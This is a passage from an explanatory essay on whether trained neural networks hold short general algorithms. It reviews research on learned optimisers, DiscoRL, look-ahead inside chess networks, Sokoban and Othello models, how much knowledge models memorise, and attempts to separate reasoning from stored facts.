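The learned algorithm in this case was readable, and much of it could be described briefly. But the result suggests that human designers had already found many of the tricks that meta-learning finds, so engineers learned less from reading the networks than they might have. A larger optimiser trained on more varied tasks might contain more unfamiliar tricks.

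Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) built VeLO, an optimiser meant to work on new problems without any tuning. One network takes a summary of each block of weights and sets up a much smaller network, which calculates the change to each weight in the block. VeLO learned by training image classifiers, small language models and many other networks. According to *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent evaluation, this training took 4,000 TPU months, equivalent to running one of Google's AI chips for more than 300 years.

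VeLO's developers claimed that it was at least four times as fast as the standard optimiser Adam with a tuned step size on half of their test tasks, and more than 16 times as fast on 14 per cent of them. They measured speed in training steps, which leaves out the extra computation VeLO needs at each step. Even ignoring that, a fourfold speed-up saves three-quarters of the computation, so VeLO would have to replace about 5,300 TPU months of training with Adam to save as much computation as was used to train VeLO itself. Users must also specify the number of training steps in advance, because VeLO's updates depend on the fraction that remains. Someone who wants to keep training until the results stop improving doesn't know that number.

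### DiscoRL

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, such as points in a video game. Hand-made learning rules usually have the agent predict its future reward. If it expects 5 more points, then scores 1 and expects 6 more, its earlier prediction was 2 points too low, and the rule corrects it. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues asked whether a machine could discover alternatives to basic ideas like predicting future reward.

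DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published in *Nature*, is a much larger attempt. Each agent chooses actions and also makes extra predictions that have no meaning at the start. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's predictions and rewards as input and determines how both the predictions and the choice of actions should change. The meta-network's weights are random at first, so the agents learn nothing useful. The researchers ran a large population of agents in different games, all with the same meta-network, and repeatedly adjusted it to improve the agents' performance until it became an effective learning rule.

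Oh and colleagues trained one version of DiscoRL, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103. Both versions trained agents for Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither had encountered. They report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing rules on several challenging benchmarks. It also worked for agents with many more weights than those used to discover it, and it improved as they added more games.

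The rule is only partly readable. The researchers found that the extra predictions capture events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and moments when the agent will be unsure what to do. This gives a programmer some idea of what information the rule uses, but not nearly enough to rewrite the rule without the network.

In a more restricted case, researchers have used a learned rule to find one they could write as an equation. They started from a family of reinforcement-learning methods that leaves one function open, trained a network to supply that function, and studied what it had learned. This gave them the idea for a new rule, which performed as well as the best available methods in simulated control tasks. So extraction can produce something engineers didn't already have, though here people had designed everything except one function. Another approach is to have language models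 propose rules as program code, which people can read from the start. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with training networks.

### Using a rule without understanding it

The layer that does one gradient step is the clearest example of a rule that is much shorter than the weights that implement it. If the layer's four matrices are each 11 by 11, it has 484 weights, but its rule is a single formula with one adjustable number, the step size. An induction head's rule can also be stated in one sentence. DiscoRL's rule may not have such a short description, because the shortest one known so far is the meta-network itself.

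All of these rules apply to more than one task, but some are much more general than others. An induction head can copy any sequence, though copying solves few problems. The gradient step can learn any rule of the form y = wx, but other layers must first turn harder problems into that form. DiscoRL is the most general because it can train agents for games it wasn't trained on, although those agents all learn from rewards.

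A learning rule is also easier to separate from facts than most skills are. The induction rule, for example, works for any tokens, including random ones. Kapl and colleagues tested whether learning from context and memorising make different demands on a network. Their networks saw eight labelled pictures of characters and had to label a ninth. During training, each character always had the same label, so a network could label the ninth picture either by finding a match among the eight or by remembering the character's label. A network that ran the same four layers three times was better than one with 12 separate layers at learning new labels from context, but worse at recalling the labels from training. An ordinary four-layer network learned from context about as well as the one that repeated its layers, so having fewer weights to memorise with may matter more than the repetition.

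Computing the gradient step directly takes about 110 multiplications per answer, compared with roughly 2,900 for the layer. But a programmer would use least squares, which long predates transformers. Extracting the induction heads from a language model wouldn't replace the model, since most of what it predicts isn't repetition. The discovery of induction heads has been more useful to designers of new architectures.

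DiscoRL shows that people can benefit from a learned algorithm without extracting it. Its developers have released the weights of Disco103, and anybody can download them and train an agent for a new game without knowing what the meta-network computes. Davis imagined that engineers would first understand a system's parts and then write better code. With a learning rule, they can skip the first step, because the network already works as a component in other programs.

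Each new agent that uses a copied learning rule still has to train from the beginning, as it would with gradient descent, so copying the rule saves computation only if agents learn faster with it. For example, an agent given a copy of the cerebral cortex's learning algorithm, if the cortex has one, would still have to learn from experience, as a child does.

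## Chess networks, where search is short and evaluation is large

A chess program tries out sequences of moves (search) and judges how good the resulting positions are (evaluation). Comparing the sizes of these two parts is one way to test the idea that intelligence consists of a short procedure and a large body of judgement.

### How the search works

A player usually has about 30 legal moves. A program that examined every sequence of six moves, three by each side, would have to judge 30⁶ (729 million) positions, most of them the result of bad moves. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on it, use a neural network to avoid most of this work. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move, which says how promising the move looks, and a value from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The program then repeats three steps:

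1. Start from the current position and keep following the move with the highest score until you reach a position that you haven't examined yet.
2. Run the network on that position.
3. Use the value it gives to update the average value of every move that led there.

After a fixed number of rounds, the program plays the move it has tried most often. The score in the first step is

Q + cP√N/(1 + n)

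where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the number of times it has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1 and N is 100. A move with an average value of 0.3 and a probability of 0.5 that the program has tried 59 times scores 0.3 + 0.5 × 10/60 = 0.38. Another move has an average value of only 0.1 and a probability of 0.2, but the program has tried it only three times, so it scores 0.1 + 0.2 × 10/4 = 0.6 and gets the next try. If its value stays at 0.1, its score soon falls below 0.38 and the program goes back to the first move.

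This search procedure fits on a page, apart from the rules of chess. A page of 60 lines of 40 characters takes 19,200 bits. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million weights, which take 442 million bits at 16 bits each, or about 23,000 times as much. The search can be short because it treats every position in the same way, whereas the network has to account for differences as small as a pawn moved by one square, which can turn a winning position into a losing one.

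### How much the search adds

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included both programs with and without search. Without search, a program can play the move with the highest probability, or it can try each legal move and choose the one that leads to the best value. These are the resulting Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength:

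| Program | Highest probability | Best value | Search with 400 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds 440 to 480 points to the better of the two searchless versions, enough that the version with search should score about 93 per cent against it. But Leela without search is almost as strong as AlphaZero with it, so better evaluation can replace a lot of search.

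Search can also replace judgement. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used crude evaluation rules written by people and compensated by examining an enormous number of positions. The more computation a program has for searching, the smaller its evaluation can be. In principle, a program that searched to the end of every game would need no evaluation beyond the rules for who has won.

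Even a very large search can misjudge a position. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes a game between Leela and Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program. Leela had a lost position but built a fortress, a defence that the opponent can't break through. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still gave itself a score of +7, when +3 normally means a better than 99 per cent chance of winning. The game was a draw. Leela's developers chose this example, so we can't infer from it how common such positions are.

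### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without a search program. They took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess website, and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. They then trained transformers on the resulting 15.3 billion estimates to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, a transformer rates every legal move and plays the one it rates highest.

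The largest transformer, with 270 million weights, solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers suggest that ratings for people and programs may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. When its five best moves all seemed almost certain to win, the transformer tended to switch aimlessly between ways of winning, so the researchers let Stockfish confirm the win and choose the move.

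The transformer can't have memorised the answers, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that it learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. It certainly learned to approximate Stockfish's answers, but different procedures can produce the same answers, as with the network that adds numbers below 100. The later paper *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) argues that such networks can combine what they know in unfamiliar positions, but its evidence is also about their moves rather than the steps that produce them.

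A network that searches internally might need many layers, because each layer can do only a limited amount of work. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a smaller transformer while keeping the number of weights the same. It solved 55 per cent of puzzles with two layers and about 80 per cent with eight. Adding more made little difference. The network therefore needs several steps, but they could be steps of a search or steps in recognising complicated patterns.

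Removing the search program didn't save much computation either. The transformer processes 79 tokens for each of about 30 legal moves, which takes roughly 1.3 trillion operations. AlphaZero uses most of its weights once for each of the 64 squares, so 400 rounds of search take about 1.4 trillion. In the tournament, AlphaZero with search was 171 Elo points stronger than the transformer.

### Looking ahead inside Leela's network

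Researchers have to examine a network's activity to find out whether it looks ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using a version of Leela's network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. They switched off the search program, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could see which squares held important information.

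"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000 on Lichess, that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity on h4 should influence its decision to move the knight to g6.

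The researchers tested this by patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the activity on one square from the altered board into a run on the original board. In layer 10, copying the activity on the square of the third move (h4 in the example) was typically enough to cut the probability of the right move from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the changed squares and the destination of the first move, even the most influential other square would typically have cut it only to 37 per cent.

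One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this single connection to zero cut the probability of the right move by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. Other heads follow the ways particular pieces move. When the third move was by a rook, for example, blocking the rook heads from carrying information away from its new square usually hurt the network's performance a lot, presumably because the network could no longer compute what the rook would do there.

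Finally, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from the network's activity, where the piece would land on the third move. The classifier was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when it used the activity of a network with random weights. Together, these results are good evidence that the network looks ahead to at least one of its own future moves before choosing the current one.

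Jenner and colleagues did not find evidence of a general search. They studied only the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares it with others. They also chose difficult positions that the network got right, and they couldn't describe the algorithm it uses to look ahead.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) filled some of these gaps. Cruz found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh was hard to detect, and evidence that the network considers alternative lines. But the mechanism depends on the type of position, whereas a hand-written search would treat all of these positions alike. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's next move goes to a different square. In some other types of position, no single head matters much.

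### When the network finds the move and doesn't play it

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They selected puzzles by nearly the same rules as Jenner and colleagues, and found 8,648 that an intermediate layer solved but the complete network got wrong, and 23,601 that the complete network got right.

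The researchers repeated the earlier tests on the puzzles the network got wrong and found the same signs of look-ahead. The winning line usually included a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. The later layers seemed to favour safe moves. When the researchers changed the activity in a late layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, the network solved 72 per cent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. So a general preference for safe moves can outweigh look-ahead in the network's choice.

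A newer Leela network makes similar mistakes. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 29 per cent and gave a pawn capture 36 per cent. The paper traces the mistake to the network overrating a defensive consideration involving another pawn. It also finds that the network evaluates different candidate moves largely in parallel.

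A beginner's search program would never make this mistake, because it would try every legal move and find the one that ends the game. Leela's network hasn't learned a reliable version of this short search. The complete program also runs a conventional search, which corrects many of the network's errors. Sandmann and colleagues found that, with enough time to search, Leela solves the puzzles its network gets wrong.

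### Plans in Sokoban and rules in Othello

Sokoban networks provide better evidence of a general planning procedure. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a warehouse but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that carries its activity over from one move to the next. The researchers found a plan in this activity that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and influences them.

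The plan gets longer and better over the first few steps. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walks in circles, which gives it more time to compute before it makes a move it can't take back. The researchers also got the trained network to work on much larger puzzles than it was trained on, which would be unlikely if it relied on a table of familiar situations but could happen if it used a procedure that builds a plan piece by piece. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) begins to set out that procedure with a mechanistic description of planning in a Sokoban network.

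The evidence from Othello points in the other direction. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs. Researchers trained a small transformer called OthelloGPT to predict legal moves from a list of the moves so far, without showing it the board, yet it keeps track of the board internally. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and could recover the board layout from all of them, with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

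In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, jylin04 (2024) found that OthelloGPT works out its internal board with many independent rules, each of which covers a small area. The results didn't rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm, such as one that updates the board after each move, but jylin04 thought it more likely that the network has only the rules.

A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* replied that this may be close to the best the architecture allows. Without loops, the network needs separate machinery to apply the flipping rule in different places. The rule covers 1,036 combinations of starting square, direction and number of discs to flip, so a network could contain a thousand local rules and still be following one rule that can be stated in a sentence. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes rules in much this way,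 by square, direction and number of discs. The network's rules have a short description if most of them fit this pattern, but not if many have their own exceptions.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, so its network might contain ideas that people have never had. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that the network contains many human chess concepts, which researchers could accurately predict from its activity.

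In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new concepts. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines its search had rejected. For each comparison, they looked for a pattern in the network's activity that was consistently stronger along the chosen line. They treated such a pattern as a candidate concept and found examples of it in other positions.

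They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the examples. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. They also removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because positions from human games could account for them too well.

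Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, took part in the next stage. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
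| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes a concept that one grandmaster apparently failed to learn, in which AlphaZero gives more weight to space than to being behind in material.

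One of the more successful examples begins with a bishop move that provokes Black into advancing a pawn by one square. White can later sacrifice the queen because the pawn's new position exposes Black's king. If the pawn hadn't moved, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move and called AlphaZero's idea "clever" after seeing it.

The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The players may have improved partly because seeing AlphaZero's solutions encouraged them to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied equally strange moves from unrelated positions would have helped test this.

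Even so, this is the best case so far of people learning something new from the inside of a trained network. However, they didn't learn a program. The researchers couldn't fully put the concepts into words, and each concept is represented by a list of numbers that only has meaning inside AlphaZero's network. The grandmasters learned from examples, as chess students usually do, and had to fit the new ideas into their existing judgement. An engineer couldn't use the same concepts to replace the network with something that needs less computation.

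### The four questions

Of the procedures in this section, tree search comes closest to a master algorithm. It is short, and AlphaZero uses it for chess, Go and shogi. But it requires exact information about what each move will lead to, which the rules of a game provide. Searching through possible conversations or business plans would first require a model of how people will respond, and that model would contain a lot of knowledge.

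Programmers can also separate search from evaluation. Leela's developers, for example, can give the same search program a new network. Inside the network, though, look-ahead and evaluation are mixed, and the training method encourages this. Training adjusts the network's move probabilities to match how often the search tried each move, so the network learns to predict a search's results without running it.

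Nobody has found a similarly short description of the evaluation. A critic in the debate about bone and steel expected the estimates that guide a search to stay large, and the evidence from chess supports this so far. Ruoss and colleagues' transformers played steadily worse as they got smaller. The network with 9 million weights was rated 2025, compared with 2299 for the one with 270 million. The smaller network still plays well with a thirtieth of the weights, which means that much of the larger one's size goes towards fairly small improvements. But there is no sign of a size at which the networks switch to a simple rule.

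The large reductions in the computation needed for evaluation have come from engineering. Modern versions of Stockfish use a network based on one that Yu Nasu developed for shogi in 2018. Its first layer adds up a column of weights for each piece on the board. Most moves change the position of only one piece, so after a move the program can subtract one column and add another instead of adding up all 30 or so again. The rest of the network is small, so Stockfish can evaluate positions quickly enough to search a huge number of them. This design works because a chess move leaves most of the board unchanged, which engineers knew without looking inside a trained network.

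## Attempts to separate general ability from stored knowledge

If a language model contains a compact general algorithm, it should be possible to remove most of the model's facts and keep its ability to reason. In June 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described an industry race towards this goal. He called such a model a "cognitive core". A post quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* gives his definition, "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". (Params, or parameters, are weights.) According to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core*, he wanted the model to run all the time on every personal computer.

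Gawronsky's *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core* quotes a podcast interview in which Karpathy suggested that even a billion weights might be enough. He expects that in 20 years people will be able to have a productive conversation with a model of that size. The model might have to look up facts, but it would detect when it lacked one.

In a 2024 post, which Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Karpathy had already explained why this would be difficult. He wrote that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. A worked physics problem shows how to reason but also contains constants and the names of laws, and a model that learns to predict the text has to learn all of it. He concluded that models must get larger before they can get smaller, because only large models can help rewrite the training text into a better form. Better data could solve the problem if the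 entanglement is only in the data, but the LessWrong commenter makes the stronger claim that it is in the network itself.

### How much a network can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used made-up biographies to measure how much knowledge a model stores. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Because the choices were random, they could calculate exactly how much information the biographies contained. Telling apart the 67,200 possible birth dates takes 16 bits. Adding 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and two pronouns brings the total to about 48 bits per person, plus a few for the name. They turned the facts into English sentences, trained models only on these, and calculated the minimum number of bits a model must have stored to predict the facts as accurately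 as it did.

The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits, a model with 100 million weights can hold the biographies of nearly 4 million people. Several architectures gave the same figure. But when seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the models stored only one-twentieth as much useful knowledge from facts repeated 100 times. When each useful passage began with a special marker, much like a website's name, they stored half as much as they did without the junk. Models trained on ordinary web text may therefore store much less than 2 bits of useful facts per weight.

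In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences instead of text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits of information, and nothing in one sequence helps to predict another, so a model can succeed only by memorising. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of one in four, someone with the model needs only 2 bits to specify that token, so the model has stored the other 9. The researchers added up the stored bits over the whole dataset. The total grew as they added more sequences, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete sequences.

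Two differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to connect facts with names across many wordings, while those of Morris and colleagues only had to continue fixed random strings, which also appeared far more often. Their training ran for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so a model with 100,000 sequences to learn saw each one about 20,000 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a test in the style of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found only 0.78 bits per weight, so no single constant applies to every network and task.

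For a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 128 billion bits in all, the three estimates give these totals:

| Bits stored per weight | Total stored | Share of the 128 billion bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 6.2 billion bits | 5% |
| 2 | 16 billion bits | 12.5% |
| 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits | 22.5% |

Morris and colleagues mention a model with about 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at 3.6 bits per weight, it could store only one bit for every 520 tokens of its training text, so it can't be mostly a copy of that text.

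Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights can store 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. This comparison depends on a guess that 20 billion words of such text contain less than one bit of knowledge per word. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a far less optimistic estimate that memorising every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion weights.

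These figures are limits on what the weights can hold, and they don't measure how much of a real model consists of facts. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. When trained on more text than that, the models memorised less and began to learn general patterns. Facts and general patterns therefore take up the same limited capacity, and measuring the total can't separate them.

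### Removing weights that store memorised text

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorised text from a language model while keeping its other abilities. They looked for combinations of weights that strongly affect the model's performance on a few texts but barely affect it on the rest.

Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, each with its own combination of weights. Disturbing one combination raises the loss by 100 on its own passage and has no effect on the other 999, so the average increase is 0.1. Disturbing a combination that every passage uses might raise the loss by just 5 on each, but the average increase is then 5. Ranking combinations by their average effect therefore puts shared combinations at the top and those specific to one memorised passage at the bottom. The researchers used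 a mathematical version of this ranking, based on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the weights change. They applied it to three of the 32 layers in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, and deleted the combinations at the bottom.

Before the change, the model could recite nearly all of a set of passages from its training text word for word. Afterwards, it could recite only 3.4 per cent of them. The researchers then compared its scores on other tasks with those of the original model:

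| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Finding facts in a text supplied with the question | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston, and the model must find the total. The edited model reasoned exactly as the original had and correctly found 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on a set of difficult mathematics questions fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its score on computer science questions stayed at about 26 per cent. The edit reduced recall of rare facts the most. The model's accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent, but it could still name most of the countries'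 largest cities that it had known before.

If models add with many narrow heuristics, we would expect this damage to arithmetic. But as Merullo and colleagues point out, a precise, sophisticated mechanism would also rank near the bottom if the model used it for few texts, so the result doesn't show that the model had memorised its sums.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build a cognitive core, because the model could still reason about facts in its prompt after losing much of its ability to recite. But the edit left most of its facts in place, so we can't tell how well it would reason without them. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The edited layers have as many weights as before, so running the model takes as much computation. Merullo and colleagues add that the deleted memories may return with further training.

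The separation was cleaner in an image classifier. The researchers had given random labels to a tenth of its training pictures, and it could learn those labels only by memorising them. After they edited two layers, the classifier gave the memorised label for 3.5 per cent of those pictures, down from 82 per cent, and the correct label for 66.5 per cent, up from 10.5 per cent. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67 to 72 per cent. Random labels are an easy case, though, because they are unrelated to anything else the network learns. A model may use a fact like the capital of France in many kinds of reasoning.

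### Cutting out a single skill

Another way to test for entanglement is to try to keep one skill and remove everything else. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) began by training small networks to classify the number of 1s at certain positions in a string as odd or even. Each of four simple tasks used four positions, and a combined task used all 16.

When the training examples included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined one within 2 billion examples, but none of the 40 did when the examples covered only the combined task. A specialised network may therefore need to learn tasks outside its speciality, which fits Karpathy's view that large general models must come first. The researchers warn that they contrived the task, and that driving a car doesn't require training on the whole internet.

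They then trained networks on two separate families of tasks and deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family. After a little retraining, the networks could often still do some of the other family's tasks, so deleting neurons had not cleanly separated the two. The amount of overlap depended heavily on the random numbers from which training started. Further training on the first family, with a penalty that encouraged the network to use fewer neurons, removed the overlap, so the network kept the first skill but could not recover the other. In these small networks, the overlap was therefore an accidental result of ordinary training.

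The researchers found less separation in a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, when they tried to keep only its ability to predict Python code. After they retrained the model, deleting the neurons that seemed least important for Python worked no better than deleting neurons at random. If the model has a distinct set of Python neurons, their method didn't find it. Their method was simple, however, and they didn't test what else the smaller models could still do.

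*On the creation of narrow AI* connects these experiments with the question of a master algorithm. If a model's general ability comes from many circuits for particular tasks, engineers should in principle be able to move the relevant circuits into a small specialist model. If it comes from a single algorithm, building a specialist as capable as the general model could be difficult. This difficulty would arise only if the algorithm were large, because a small one could be included in every specialist without making it much larger.

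### Making networks smaller without understanding them

Engineers commonly shrink a trained network by pruning it, storing its weights with lower precision, or distilling it into a smaller one.

Michaud and colleagues compared pruning with distillation as ways to turn a 2,400-neuron network that recognised handwritten digits into a smaller one that recognised only the even digits. Pruning and retraining could reliably produce networks with fewer than 25 neurons that were at least 97 per cent accurate, but distillation and training a small network from scratch could not. In Llama-3.2-1B, they deleted up to 80 per cent of the neurons and recovered the lost performance on Python with further training. The model's neurons use about 800 million of its 1.2 billion weights, so deleting 80 per cent of them roughly halves its size.

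For a given size and performance on Python, pruning also needed less additional data than distilling a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, into a new network. But the pruned model started with what Llama-3.2-1B had already learned, while the new network started with random weights. The comparison is therefore most useful to somebody who already has a suitable model to prune.

Lower precision mainly saves memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller version performs the same number of multiplications but usually runs faster because the processor has less data to fetch. Allen-Zhu and Li found that reducing the weights to 8 bits lost none of the stored facts, while reducing them to 4 bits cut the amount of knowledge stored from 2 bits per weight to 0.7. Morris and colleagues note that other researchers have reduced weights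 to less than 2 bits each and kept much of a model's usefulness. This may be because ordinary models are not as full of facts as Allen-Zhu and Li's were, and newer methods may also lose less.

Engineers can prune a network without understanding it because they can measure how much the loss rises when they remove a component, and retraining can repair much of the damage. Lower precision works because a 16-bit weight stores only a few bits of useful information. When Morris and colleagues trained models with 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones, the information stored rose only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight. Distillation works because a large model supplies a probability for every possible next token, which gives the small model more information than the single token that came next in the text.

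A mixture-of-experts model also saves computation by using only some of its weights for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models that had 32 groups of weights, called experts, and used 8.8 per cent of their weights at a time. Ordinary models with the same total number of weights stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge. So a network can store many facts without processing them all for every token, and removing those facts would save less computation than their share of the weights suggests.

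### Small models and large teachers

Some small models reason surprisingly well. This could be a sign that general ability needs few weights, but their success may also depend heavily on the larger models used to train them. AI companies have usually built ever larger models and distilled smaller ones from them, as Goedecke notes in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*. Karpathy's 2024 post describes a similar "staircase of improvement" in which each model helps to produce the training data for the next.

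If a model with a billion weights reasons as well as one with 100 billion, then a billion weights are enough to describe that reasoning, even if the developers needed a teacher model to find them. Training the teacher adds to the cost, however. Using a teacher also makes good test results harder to interpret, because a student trained on a million worked solutions may do well on similar problems without having a method that works on others.

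To test whether a small model has a general method, researchers could give it and its teacher unfamiliar kinds of problems, along with all the facts needed to solve them, and compare their performance. They could also train models of increasing size on the same data. If larger models recalled more facts but reasoned no better, that would be good evidence for a compact core. If both abilities kept improving together, that would support the commenter's view. Merullo and colleagues propose something similar as future work, since their results suggest that developers might be able to train smaller models that specialise in reasoning.

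### Skills as many separate units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory that leaves little room for a master algorithm. It tries to explain why a language model's loss falls smoothly as developers add weights, even though particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. According to the theory, a model learns a very large number of separate units, called quanta, each of which is a piece of knowledge or a skill. A model either has a unit or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. (Engineers also use the word "quantization" for storing weights with lower precision, which has nothing to do with this theory.)

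Suppose the k-th most useful unit helps with a share of the text proportional to

k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. After a model has learned the first n units, the loss it could still avoid by learning the rest is proportional to the sum of the remaining shares, which is approximately

n^−α

If every unit takes up the same number of weights, the avoidable loss falls with the size of the model in the same way. The researchers measured an α of about 0.083 in the Pythia family of language models. At that value, halving the avoidable loss would take 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many units. If the theory is right, language models have a very large number of rarely useful things left to learn.

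The researchers first tested the theory on 500 odd-or-even tasks, some much more common than others. The networks learned each task fairly suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly. The researchers then looked for units in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well and grouped those that would change its weights in similar ways during training. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicts −1.08, and the difference is within the researchers' estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2.

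They compare their units to the simple processes in Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. They also suggest that people might one day translate the units into code and run them without the network. This would fulfil part of Davis's hope, but the code would presumably be a huge library.

The theory does not rule out a compact core, however, because facts and skills are the same kind of unit in it. The loss would fall the same way whether the general skills were all among the first few thousand units, followed almost entirely by facts, or new skills kept appearing throughout.

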